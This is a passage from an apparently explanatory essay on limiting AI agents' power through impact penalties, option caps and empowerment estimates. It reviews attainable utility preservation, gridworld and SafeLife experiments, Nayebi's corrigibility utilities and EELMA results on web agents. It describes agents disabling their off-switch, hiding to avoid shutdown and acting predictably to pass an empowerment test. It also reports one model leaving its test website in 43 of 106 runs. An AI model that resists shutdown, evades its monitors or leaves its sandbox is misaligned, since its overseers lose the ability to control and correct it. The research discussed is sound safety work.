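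Krakovna's laboratory is a fairly convincing example of a disaster that a measure of power could miss. The agent there can cause a pandemic with the power its job already gives it, and the escaped virus may not increase that power. If so, a measure that responds only to gains would miss the pandemic. A measure that also counts losses might detect it, if the pandemic closed off enough of the agent's options, but would also flag many harmless changes that do the same. So a value-free measure may be a reasonable warning sign that an agent is gaining power, but a cap that has to prevent particular disasters needs someone to specify them.

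An agent's usefulness also affects safety, because companies have more reason to loosen a limit that forbids harmless projects. Turner told AXRP that competition had made him less excited about impact limits. He imagined a knob that controls how much impact an AI system may have. Even if researchers designed the knob correctly, companies would be under pressure to turn it up a little higher, and with many companies deciding independently, he expected someone to turn it too far.

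### The same dispute about people

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about how to compare people's advantages. John Rawls proposed comparing their shares of *primary goods*, such as income and wealth, which people can use to pursue almost any idea of a good life. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI agents may come to play a similar role, because agents could help people get more of whatever they value. But they point out that two people with identical agents may get very different results if one has better hardware or more skill.

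Amartya Sen raised this kind of objection to primary goods in his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?". People convert goods into results at different rates. Someone who can't walk may need much more money than other people to get around, so an equal income leaves that person less able to travel. Sen proposed comparing people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Rawls's primary goods correspond to a cap on holdings, and Sen's capabilities to a cap on options. But Sen wanted to ensure that people had enough, while a cap is meant to keep an agent from having too much.

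Sen then faced the question of which capabilities count and how much weight each should get. He accepted in the lecture that the weights would depend on the culture, and in later work he refused to lay down a fixed list. He wanted people to settle the matter through public discussion. He also argued that they often don't need exact weights, because one situation may rank above another under every weighting that anyone in the discussion finds reasonable.

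The same approach can compare an agent that can complete only projects 1 to 4 with one that can complete only projects 8 and 9. Suppose each goal rewards one project, and everyone agrees that projects 8 and 9 should each have three to ten times the weight of each of the first four. The second agent then has the higher reading under every accepted weighting, because even at three times the weight, projects 8 and 9 together outweigh the first four. If the range were one to five times, the order would depend on the weighting, so the agents would stay unranked. A regulator could still use this partial ranking by choosing a reference agent instead of a number, and allowing only agents whose reading is no higher than the reference agent's under every accepted weighting.

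Martha Nussbaum thought that the approach needed a definite list if it was to support claims about justice. Hers has ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation with other people
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's environment

Nussbaum set a separate minimum for each capability, so a government can't make up for poor health by giving people more opportunities for play. A cap can work the same way, with a maximum for each dangerous outcome instead of one limit on the average. If each goal rewards one of the ten projects at random, an agent that can complete only project 8 has a POWER of 0.10, compared with 0.40 for the agent that can complete projects 1 to 4. A separate limit on project 8 stops the first agent even if its POWER is under a limit on the average. Nussbaum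 treated her list as open to revision, but Sen still objected to theorists fixing one list for every purpose without public discussion.

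## Turning the measure into a limit, and what experiments found

A rule-maker who has chosen a measure and a set of goals still has to decide what happens when the reading is high. An option cap sets a *ceiling*, a fixed number c that the reading must never exceed:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)\le c$$

The alternative is a *penalty* on change, which forbids nothing but costs the agent reward.

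### Why researchers have mostly used penalties

A ceiling on an agent's power requires a number, which means little without the goal distribution and discount factor used to calculate it. A penalty uses only differences between measurements, so nobody has to decide how much power is too much. It does require a weight, which sets how much task reward the agent loses for a given change in power, and a baseline situation to compare the agent's options with.

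Most published work uses penalties, partly because it began with a different problem. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) wanted to limit the damage an agent does when its designers have written the wrong reward function and will correct it later. If a factory robot has already broken the equipment, the correction comes too late, so lost options matter at least as much as gained ones. Turner and colleagues considered having the agent maximise reward subject to fixed constraints, but objected that designers may be unable to specify all the relevant ones. That objection is weaker against a ceiling on POWER, which is a single constraint.

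Penalties are also easier to build into a learning agent, because an ordinary learning algorithm can treat the reduced reward like any other reward. A penalty always leaves the agent with a best action, while a ceiling may rule out every action. If a customer might send the agent 6 units of cash at any moment, every action could put it over the ceiling, including doing nothing. The rule-maker would then have to accept a small chance that the agent exceeds the ceiling or make it give the cash back.

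### The penalty formula

In attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, R<sub>1</sub> to R<sub>n</sub>, which serve only to measure change. Let Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) be the value, for goal R<sub>i</sub>, of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally for R<sub>i</sub> afterwards. Doing nothing is written ∅. The agent's reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

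The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal, compared with idling for one step. The denominator, called the scale, is the agent's total ability to achieve those goals if it idles. Without it, multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would multiply the penalty by ten, even though the goals would be the same. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against the task.

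Suppose an agent has 4 units of compute, γ is 0.9, and the designer picks two auxiliary goals, one rewarding only project 2 and the other only project 8. Someone offers the agent 6 units of cash, which take one step to collect. The table gives the penalty before multiplying by λ, and the agent's POWER afterwards, weighting the same two goals equally.

| What the agent does | Penalty ÷ scale | POWER afterwards |
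|---|---|---|
| Collects the cash when the offer is about to lapse | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collects the cash when the offer stays open | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Completes project 4 | 1.00 | 0 |

The penalty for a standing offer is tiny because an agent that idles can still collect the cash one step later. By contrast, a ceiling of 0.50 would require the operator to close off the offer before deploying the agent, because the agent's POWER is already 0.95 while the offer is open.

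Completing project 4 incurs as large a penalty as collecting the cash from a lapsing offer, because finishing project 4 makes it impossible to complete project 2. Turner and colleagues found the same effect in their experiments. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale, and the agent's net reward was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task.

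The agent can learn the Q-values as it acts, using a standard method called Q-learning. After action a takes the agent from s to s′, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) towards R<sub>i</sub>(s, a) + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(s′, a′). It does this for every auxiliary goal and for R<sub>AUP</sub>, and the agent uses the Q-value estimates for R<sub>AUP</sub> to choose its actions. Turner and colleagues prove that all these estimates converge in a finite MDP, under the usual assumptions about exploration and learning rates.

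They describe λ loosely as the designer's belief about how badly the reward function might be wrong, and suggest lowering it until the agent behaves usefully. In his thesis, Turner derived a value for λ in a simplified setting where the designers reveal the true goal to the agent with the same probability p at every step. Until then, the agent has to prepare for a whole distribution of goals. The right weight on a closely related penalty is p/(1 − p), the odds that the agent learns the goal at a given step, which is 0.67 for p = 0.4 and about 0.01 for p = 0.01.

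The thesis says that this weight grows without limit as p approaches 0, and concludes that an agent should be more cautious the later it expects correction. This is a mistake, because p/(1 − p) falls to 0 as p does. The thesis also shows that if correction never comes, the agent can do no better than maximise its average reward, which is consistent with the weight falling to 0.

### Three baselines

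The formula compares each action with idling for one step, but the comparison could be with something else. Turner and colleagues describe three baselines:

- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began. With this baseline, the agent can incur a penalty for changes it didn't cause, such as the moving hands of a clock.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. Suppose a robot earns reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot incurs a penalty for as long as the vase is intact, and it may collect its reward and then put the vase back.
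- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world that would follow if the agent idled now, given everything it has already done. The robot incurs at most one penalty for the rescue, and has no reason to undo it.

Stepwise inaction is the best baseline for avoiding side effects, but it is the least like a cap. Once an agent has collected 6 units of cash, it incurs no further penalty for holding them. With either of the other baselines, the agent would keep incurring a penalty while its options stayed above the baseline, which is closer to how a ceiling works.

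### Gains, losses or both

Relative reachability, the earlier measure from Krakovna and colleagues, counts only losses. Attainable utility preservation also counts gains. Turner and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent whose operators are about to switch it off. By hiding, the agent could achieve far more than it could once switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which restates the method, adds that penalising both gains and losses helps to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

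A cap on options needs to count gains, and losses are mostly irrelevant to it. The own-objective variant discussed earlier penalises only gains, but the formal justification in Turner's thesis supports a penalty for losing options, not for gaining them. If the designers reveal the true goal at step t, the agent's expected score is the average reward it collects up to then, plus γ<sup>t+1</sup> times its POWER at step t. The best agent for this problem therefore tries to have more POWER when the correction arrives, and might well collect the 6 units of cash. Turner warns that this can be a bad idea, since an agent maximising its own POWER might stop people from correcting it.

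### The off-switch and delayed effects

Comparing actions one step ahead can miss a large gain even when the penalty counts gains. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250.

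If the agent disables the switch immediately, its value is 250. They put the value of idling at 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, though by their own definition it should arguably be 0, since the agent is on at every step either way. But if the agent idles twice, it ends up switched off with a value of 0, so the real difference is 250.

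The proposed remedy is for the agent to look further ahead with a model of the world. It compares the state it would reach by disabling the switch and then idling with the state it would reach by idling throughout. One state has a value of 250 and the other 0, so the penalty reflects the full difference.

Looking ahead works for an opportunity that lapses within the period the model covers, but not for the standing offer of cash, which is still open after nine or ninety idle steps. Taking the cash hardly changes the agent's options, because it effectively had them all along, and only a limit on the level would register them.

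### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, in which an agent moves from square to square for at most 20 steps:

- In *Options*, the agent can reach its goal quickly by pushing a crate into a corner, where it stays stuck.
- In *Damage*, a person paces across the agent's path, and the agent should not bump into them.
- In *Correction*, the agent is switched off after two steps unless it disables the off-switch.
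- In *Offset*, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and should not put it back.
- In *Interference*, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should not block it.

The agent scored 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points for the side effect, though it couldn't observe the loss. In Correction, it can't reach the goal without interfering with the switch, so the best outcome is to be switched off before finishing. By default, the experimenters used 30 random auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a reward between 0 and 1, and set γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. All the agents in the table except the standard agent and the version "without a model" planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

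| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No penalty (standard) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Penalty on losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
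| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The standard agent passes Offset and Interference because those worlds test for bad incentives that a penalty can create. Relative reachability fails two worlds, but this is weak evidence against reachability as a measure. The tested version used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and the attainable-utility agents with those features failed the same worlds. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five worlds with their baseline and a penalty on both gains and losses.

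The failure of the agent without a model in Correction matters most for a cap, because Correction is the only one of the five worlds that tests whether an agent will gain options its operators want to deny it. The agent compared actions one step ahead, so it registered almost none of the gain from disabling the switch. It left the switch alone only when the weight λ was above 1, and at that setting it never reached the goal in the other worlds where reaching a goal ends the episode.

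### SafeLife

Environments with only dozens of states are too small to show whether the method works in a complicated world. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley presented a harder test, a game built on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The two researchers wrote that impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

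In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied the penalty in SafeLife, which has billions of states, too many to give each its own random reward. They let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps, then trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent 1 million steps learning to increase that number, then 3.9 million learning its task under the penalty while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

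The agent's task was to create or remove cells of certain colours. Green cells didn't affect its reward, and the side-effect score measured how far their final pattern differed from the one that would have developed without the agent. The table compares the agent with one trained without a penalty, using the same algorithm, PPO.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
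|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

These are large reductions for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. A second set of runs on the easy task reduced side effects less, to just over half, and kept 98% of the reward. Most tests trained and evaluated the agent on the same eight environments, and side effects tended to increase when it trained on more.

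A much cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from their starting state, reduced side effects more on two of the four tasks, though the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, this penalty failed, and the agent usually wandered and earned nothing. So measuring options had the clearest advantage in a world that changes by itself.

Two results don't fit the theory well. In the gridworlds, more auxiliary goals led to fewer side effects, but in SafeLife four or eight goals worked worse than one, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why. The agent also sometimes learned its task faster with the penalty than without it. The researchers suspect the penalty was partly guiding the agent toward completing the task. If so, some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with preserving options. At high values of λ, the agent stopped moving.

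### What success with random goals shows

In the Options gridworld, five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues argue that if the values of different goals were unrelated, an enormous number of random goals would be needed before one happened to resemble the designers' real goal. But abilities seem to rise and fall together in that world, and the result suggests that the choice of goals may matter less than the arithmetic on goal distributions implies.

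But the gridworld was very favourable to random goals. It contains an agent, a crate and some walls, and its states record nothing else. A crate stuck in a corner puts many of those states out of reach, so it affects how well the agent could achieve nearly any random goal. The designers had already decided what mattered when they chose what a state would record.

Turner later tested the claim more directly. He let the agent act for 10 steps, then gave it a new goal and scored how well it could do from there. With 1,000 new random goals, the agent trained with the penalty beat an agent without one on 78% of goals in Options but only 49% in Damage. He couldn't explain the difference. Both agents could probably still reach most places after the collision in Damage, so the collision would have little effect on how well they could do on a typical random goal, however much it matters to people.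 The penalised agent did far better on the goal the designers had in mind, but as Turner notes, he had designed the method to pass those cases.

SafeLife is a stronger test because it is larger, but its auxiliary goal came from a network trained on the game's own images rather than from a random draw over all possible goals. When the experimenters used a random combination of pixels instead, the penalty had no benefit on the task of removing cells. The two goals therefore gave quite different protection, although neither was deliberately given information about side effects.

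None of these worlds contains anything to buy, sell or borrow, or anyone to persuade. The experiments show that a penalty can stop an agent from wrecking things in a small, closed world and, with a good enough model, from disabling a switch. They don't show whether a penalty based on random goals would detect an agent converting one resource into another, because the agents had nothing to convert. Testing that would require a world with several routes to the same result, and auxiliary goals chosen by someone who didn't know which routes it contained.

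### Ranking the penalty above the task

Any penalty with a fixed weight has the weakness that an agent with enough to gain will accept it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a way round this. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives the agent five separate utilities, in order of priority:

1. deference, which means waiting for a person's approval
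2. preserving people's access to the off-switch
3. truthfulness
4. low impact, measured by a version of attainable utility preservation
5. the task itself

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>5</sub> far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the rest. If the task utility lies between −B and B, and the smallest non-zero impact penalty is c, then α<sub>4</sub> must be more than 2Bα<sub>5</sub>/c. With B = 1 and c = 0.01, for example, the weights 304, 203, 202, 201 and 1 satisfy all the paper's conditions for a single round. The smallest non-zero penalty then lowers the sum by 2.01, and the task can change it by at most 2.

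This makes the penalty work like a constraint, as long as the task utility is bounded and impact can't be arbitrarily small. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also puts a constraint ahead of the agent's own objective, in this case a constraint on harm to others, and works out when a penalty is enough. It observes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own future options.

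Nayebi also adapts the penalty to an agent that can't observe everything. Let b be the agent's beliefs about the state of the world before it acts, which stand in for the result of doing nothing, and b′ its beliefs afterwards. Let there be k auxiliary utilities u<sub>i</sub>, each between 0 and 1, and let ū<sub>i</sub>(b) be the value of u<sub>i</sub> that the agent expects given beliefs b. The penalty is

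$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|\bar u_i(b)-\bar u_i(b')\big|$$

This formula measures how much the agent expects each u<sub>i</sub> to change. It contains no optimal values, so it measures options only if the designer builds them into u<sub>i</sub>. If u<sub>i</sub> is 1 when project 8 is complete, an agent that acquires 6 units of cash incurs no penalty. If u<sub>i</sub> is 1 when project 8 is within the agent's reach, the same acquisition incurs a penalty of 1. But the designer then has to work out in advance which holdings put project 8 within reach, a calculation that optimal value was supposed to do.

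### What the theorems assume

Nayebi's first theorem concerns a single round in which the agent can act, shut itself down, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. With suitable weights, the agent's best policy is always to wait, leave the off switch working, tell the truth and incur no impact penalty. Whether it acts then depends on a person's approval rather than on the penalty, and that person could approve an action that gives the agent a great deal of power.

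The proof assumes that some truthful message has no penalty, and that the penalty only affects which truthful message the agent sends. The first assumption may fail if the approved task would itself change one of the auxiliary utilities, because every message that leads to approval then brings a penalty. The penalty outweighs the task, so the agent could have a reason to choose true statements that make the person more likely to refuse.

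A later theorem covers many rounds, utilities learned with some error, and agents that create other agents. It assumes that the new agents inherit the same five utilities and that the gaps between the weights are wide compared with everything the agent could gain later. According to Nayebi, suitable weights exist only if γ is below 1/3 at best, and for higher values designers would have to clip the rewards. The real limit appears to be stricter, because the three highest weights must all exceed α<sub>4</sub>, and α<sub>1</sub> must exceed it by at least half. Under the paper's condition, γ must then be below 0.1, so a reward one step away counts for less than a tenth of the same reward now. The gridworld experiments used a γ of 0.996.

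Errors also accumulate quickly at such a low γ. The bound on the chance of any failure over T rounds contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ<sup>2</sup> + … + 1/γ<sup>T−1</sup>. At γ = 0.1, this factor exceeds a billion after ten rounds, so the bound is uninformative unless the learned utilities and the agent's planning are almost perfect.

Nayebi also proves that when an attacker may have changed an agent's values, no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof takes any computer program and builds an agent that runs it and misbehaves only if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always predict misbehaviour could then predict whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing showed is impossible. The same argument would apply to an algorithm that decides whether any given agent will ever exceed an option cap.

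The result doesn't rule out checking a finite model, or a particular agent for a fixed number of steps. Nayebi shows that the fixed-length check can feasibly be done by running the agent repeatedly and estimating how often it misbehaves. But an agent passes the test in the proof if the estimate is below 1/4, while the definition of safety requires the probability of misbehavior to be 0, so an agent that misbehaved in one run out of ten would usually pass.

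The paper reports no experiments. It suggests that developers could estimate impact in language models from distances between the models' internal representations, and says that scaling this up to agents that use tools for hours will require richer data.

The most important claim about the choice of goals is that the proofs need "no specific choice" of auxiliary utilities, provided these are different enough from the agent's other utilities. This is roughly true of the proofs, which use only the size of the penalty and the existence of an option with no penalty. They would work even if every auxiliary utility were about the colour of the office walls. But they guarantee only that the penalty is zero, which means that an action is harmless or reversible only if the auxiliary utilities would have registered the harm. If those utilities cover only projects 1 to 4, the agent can collect the 6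 units of cash without any penalty, and raising α<sub>4</sub> makes no difference.

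## Estimating what a real agent could do

A ceiling on POWER and a penalty for changing it both require measuring the agent's actual situation. In the ten-project example, the numbers come from a model in which someone has written down every state, action and result. Computers can do the same calculation for larger models, but there is no ready-made model for an agent that uses software tools and the internet.

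### Computing the measure in a known model

The standard method is *value iteration*. It starts with a guess at the optimal value of every state and improves all the guesses in repeated sweeps. For a goal R, each sweep replaces the old guess V<sub>k</sub> with

$$V_{k+1}(s)=R(s)+\gamma\max_a\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,V_k(s')$$

Each sweep sets the value of every state to its own reward plus the discounted value of the best move from it. Suppose a goal rewards only project 8, γ is 0.9, and the first guess is 0 everywhere. For the agent with 4 units of compute and 6 of cash, the value of the starting state is 0 after one sweep, 0.9 after two and 1.71 after three. With more sweeps, it approaches the correct value of 9. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, about 460 sweeps bring POWER within 0.01 of its correct value.

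The computer repeats this for each goal, or for a sample if there are too many, and averages the results. With 1,000 goals whose rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the estimate will usually be within about 0.01 of the true value, which is 0.80 for the agent without cash and 0.91 for the agent with cash.

The first guess determines whether stopping early gives a reading that is too low or too high. Guesses that start at 0 rise towards the true value, so stopping early gives a reading that is too low. If they start at the highest possible value, which is 10 at γ = 0.9, they fall towards the true value, and the early reading is too high, which is the safe direction for a cap. For example, the agent without cash can't complete project 8 at all, so its guesses fall from 10 to 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on towards 0. In a known model, the rule-maker can use both starting points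 to narrow the range that contains the true reading.

This method becomes impractical as the model grows, but a large computer could manage a model with 30 yes-or-no facts. Such a model has about a billion states, so 460 sweeps for each of 1,000 goals would take roughly 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> updates. A model with 60 facts has about a billion times as many states.

An agent that browses the web, runs code and sends email acts by writing text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, it can write about 10<sup>47</sup> different ten-item messages, and the model would need the probability of every reply to each one. A faster computer wouldn't be enough, because nobody knows those probabilities. A simplified model would be easier to compute, but its readings would leave out any conversion that the simplification removed.

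### Permissions and effects

Computer security researchers have a similar problem with ordinary programs. They distinguish a program's *permissions*, the operations the system lets it perform directly, from its *authority*, all the effects it can cause, whether directly or through other programs.

Suppose an agent has 4 units of compute, no cash and no permission to spend any. It may send requests to a purchasing program, which has 6 units of cash and buys work for anyone who asks. The agent's own holdings would limit it to projects 1 to 4, but with these requests it can complete all ten. An auditor who checked only what the agent was allowed to spend would miss this.

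Permissions can also change as programs run. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models these changes with a table that has a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands alter the table. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. The "safety" problem is to determine whether any sequence of commands could give a particular user or program a particular right.

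Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system, even under weak assumptions. The table can grow without limit and simulate any computer program, which is the same obstacle as in Nayebi's proof about corrigibility. An algorithm can answer the question for restricted systems. For example, if nobody can add rows or columns, the number of possible tables is finite, and a computer could in principle check them all. But even ten programs, ten files and three kinds of right give 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, possible tables.

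The question is much easier to decide for some restricted systems. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter on this work, describes a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, for which deciding it takes time proportional to the system's size. Even so, restricted cases need careful proofs. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper. In one, a proof about systems whose commands each make a single change wrongly assumed that such systems are monotonic, which roughly means that an analysis can ignore commands that take something away.

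Like the safety problem, a cap on what an agent could achieve depends on what could happen under any sequence of commands, not on what programs usually do. The results suggest that an operator who wants such a cap should restrict the system until it is feasible to work out what could happen, for example by giving the agent a few tools with fixed effects instead of a general-purpose command line. The operator also has to account for programs such as the purchasing program, because an agent can use their rights without acquiring any of its own.

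### Estimating empowerment from behaviour

Another approach is to run the agent and work from what happens. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, did this to evaluate agents without having to design tasks and scoring rules by hand. Ordinary empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions could carry about later states. They estimated *effective empowerment*, the information that its actions actually carry:

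$$\mathcal E(\pi)=\mathbb E_{s_t}\big[I(a_t;s_*\mid s_t)\big]$$

Here π is the agent's current policy, a<sub>t</sub> is the action it takes in state s<sub>t</sub>, and s<sub>*</sub> is the state at a randomly chosen later moment. The discount factor γ determines how far ahead that moment tends to be. The average is over the states the agent visits.

Their method, EELMA, works from text records of many runs. A pretrained language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers. Neural networks then learn to pick out the observation that really came later from a batch that includes observations from other runs. They learn two scores for each candidate: f, which uses the current observation and the action, and g, which uses only the observation. If knowing the action makes the real future easier to pick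 out, the action probably influenced it. The estimate is the average difference between the scores:

$$\widehat{\mathcal E}=\mathbb E\big[f(o_t,a_t,o_*)-g(o_t,o_*)\big]$$

The formula contains no goals, but the researchers recorded agents that were pursuing assigned goals. The estimate therefore still depends on which tasks the agents received.

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two games small enough to calculate effective empowerment directly, by counting how often each action led to each later state. One was a five-by-five gridworld with three versions, in which boxes shut the agent in, left it a way out, or shut it in but could be pushed aside. The other was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, here with four disks, three rods and 81 possible arrangements. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values. As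 expected, the gridworld agent had the least empowerment when shut in by boxes it couldn't move and the most when it could move them.

A high rank correlation means that the estimates put states in nearly the right order, but a cap also requires the values themselves to be accurate. In an appendix, the average estimate for the gridworld is too high, at 0.149 bits against a directly calculated 0.134. For the Tower of Hanoi it is too low, at 0.223 bits against 0.295.

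The researchers also had a language model reword the observations. Counting then worked badly because it treats each wording as a separate state. EELMA's typical error was only 0.05 bits in the gridworld and 0.13 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. But the appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits for the reworded Tower of Hanoi. That is less than a tenth of the true average, which is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.13 bits.

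### Results on websites and with software tools

Song and colleagues then applied EELMA to WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites. The table gives estimated empowerment in bits and the share of tasks completed for three of the four models they tested. All four date from April 2025 or earlier, and current models are much more capable.

| Website | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
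|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.42, 11% | 0.51, 14% | 0.38, 12% |
| Reddit | 0.42, 5% | 0.71, 14% | 0.39, 17% |
| Shopping | 0.50, 16% | 0.69, 13% | 0.55, 15% |
| Shopping administration | 0.36, 9% | 0.46, 15% | 0.36, 17% |

The researchers compared empowerment with discounted reward, which gives more credit for finishing quickly. The rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the sites. There was no clear relationship on Shopping, where they suspect that reasoning about prices mattered more than navigation. Across all the sites and models together, the correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best of the simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was.

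GPT-4o had the highest empowerment on every site, although o3 completed more tasks on two of them and GPT-4o completed the fewest of the three agents on Shopping. A cap of 0.50 bits on the Reddit site would have stopped GPT-4o and allowed o3, which was slower but more successful.

The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on the Reddit tasks but had fairly high empowerment. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the copy of Reddit for outside websites, often the real Reddit. Song and colleagues say this inflated the estimate, because the outside sites didn't help with the tasks. For a cap, the higher estimate looks more like a success of the measure, since an agent that gets out of its test environment does have more options.

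τ-bench tests customer-service agents that use software tools. When three sizes of Qwen2.5 served its airline customers, EELMA's estimate of empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward. For retail customers, the estimate fell with size because the smaller models invented invalid tool calls, which produced a variety of error messages, and EELMA counted that variety as control. All three models completed only 3% to 7% of the retail tasks.

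In the test most relevant to a cap, the researchers removed the automatic login from the shopping administration site, so the agent had to find and enter the username and password. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials had an average estimate of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure gives an idea of the size of the errors. Still, the estimate rose when the agent gained access to more of the site, although EELMA was given no information that logging in mattered. An operator could use such a rise as a warning that an agent has just acquired a new power. The extra cost would be small, since training EELMA on WebArena added only about 5% to the cost of running the agents.

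### Why this estimate can't enforce a cap

Effective empowerment depends on what the agent chooses to do. Suppose an agent has ten projects within reach and always completes project 3. Its action is certain in advance, so its effective empowerment is 0 bits. An agent that can complete only projects 1 to 4 and picks among them evenly has 2 bits, if the later moment comes after the project is finished. A cap of 1 bit would stop the second agent and allow the first, even though the first has more options. An agent that wanted to pass could behave predictably during the test.

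Song and colleagues calculated a maximum in the small games, using an algorithm that searches for the most informative mix of actions. They found that agents fell further short of it as the games gained boxes or disks. They didn't calculate a maximum for the websites or the tools, where it would matter most for setting a cap.

EELMA also learns its two scores by maximising lower bounds on information. A lower bound on what an agent controls can prove that the agent exceeds a cap, but not that it complies. The final estimate is weaker still, because it is the difference between the two scores, which is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound. This is how the average could be too high in the gridworld and too low in the Tower of Hanoi.

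The theory connecting empowerment to capability has the same problem. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem which states, for γ close to 1, that

$$\sqrt{\mathcal E(\pi)}\ \le\ \frac{\beta}{e}\,J(\pi)$$

J is the agent's average discounted reward over many goals, plus a bonus for varying its actions. β describes how strongly the agent favours better actions, and e is about 2.718. The theorem assumes that the agent could end up in any state, that it favours better actions according to a particular formula, and that every way of dividing a fixed total reward among the states is equally likely.

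Using a uniform distribution is itself a choice about goals, although the paper calls the measure goal-agnostic. It gives project 8 the same weight as every other project, however dangerous project 8 is. The inequality also sets only a minimum for J, so high empowerment implies high average reward, but an agent with low empowerment could still earn high reward. Capping empowerment therefore doesn't cap capability.

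The researchers acknowledge that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over what other agents believe and do. An agent might therefore have a low empowerment score even if it could persuade an employee to run a job for it.

Current behaviour is too narrow a thing for a cap to limit, but optimal value is too generous, since the best policy may include typing a password the agent doesn't know. A more useful quantity lies in between. Let H be the set of ways in which someone could run the agent, including its prompt, memory, tools, time limit and any extra training, and let π<sub>h</sub> be its policy under set-up h. If H includes the current set-up and the model of the world includes all the tools, then

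$$\mathbb E_R\big[V^{\pi_{\text{now}}}_R(s)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb E_R\Big[\max_{h\in H}V^{\pi_h}_R(s)\Big]\ \le\ \mathbb E_R\big[V^*_R(s)\big]$$

The middle term is how well this agent could do on each goal with the set-up in H that works best for that goal. Testers can try only some of these set-ups, so their best result is again a lower bound. If an agent fails all 300 independent attempts at a task, testers can be 95% confident that its chance of success is below 1%, but only for the set-up they used.

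### Different results with the same holdings

An agent's set-up can greatly change its effective empowerment. In one of Song and colleagues' gridworlds, removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced it from 0.19 bits to 0.01, with the same model and grid.

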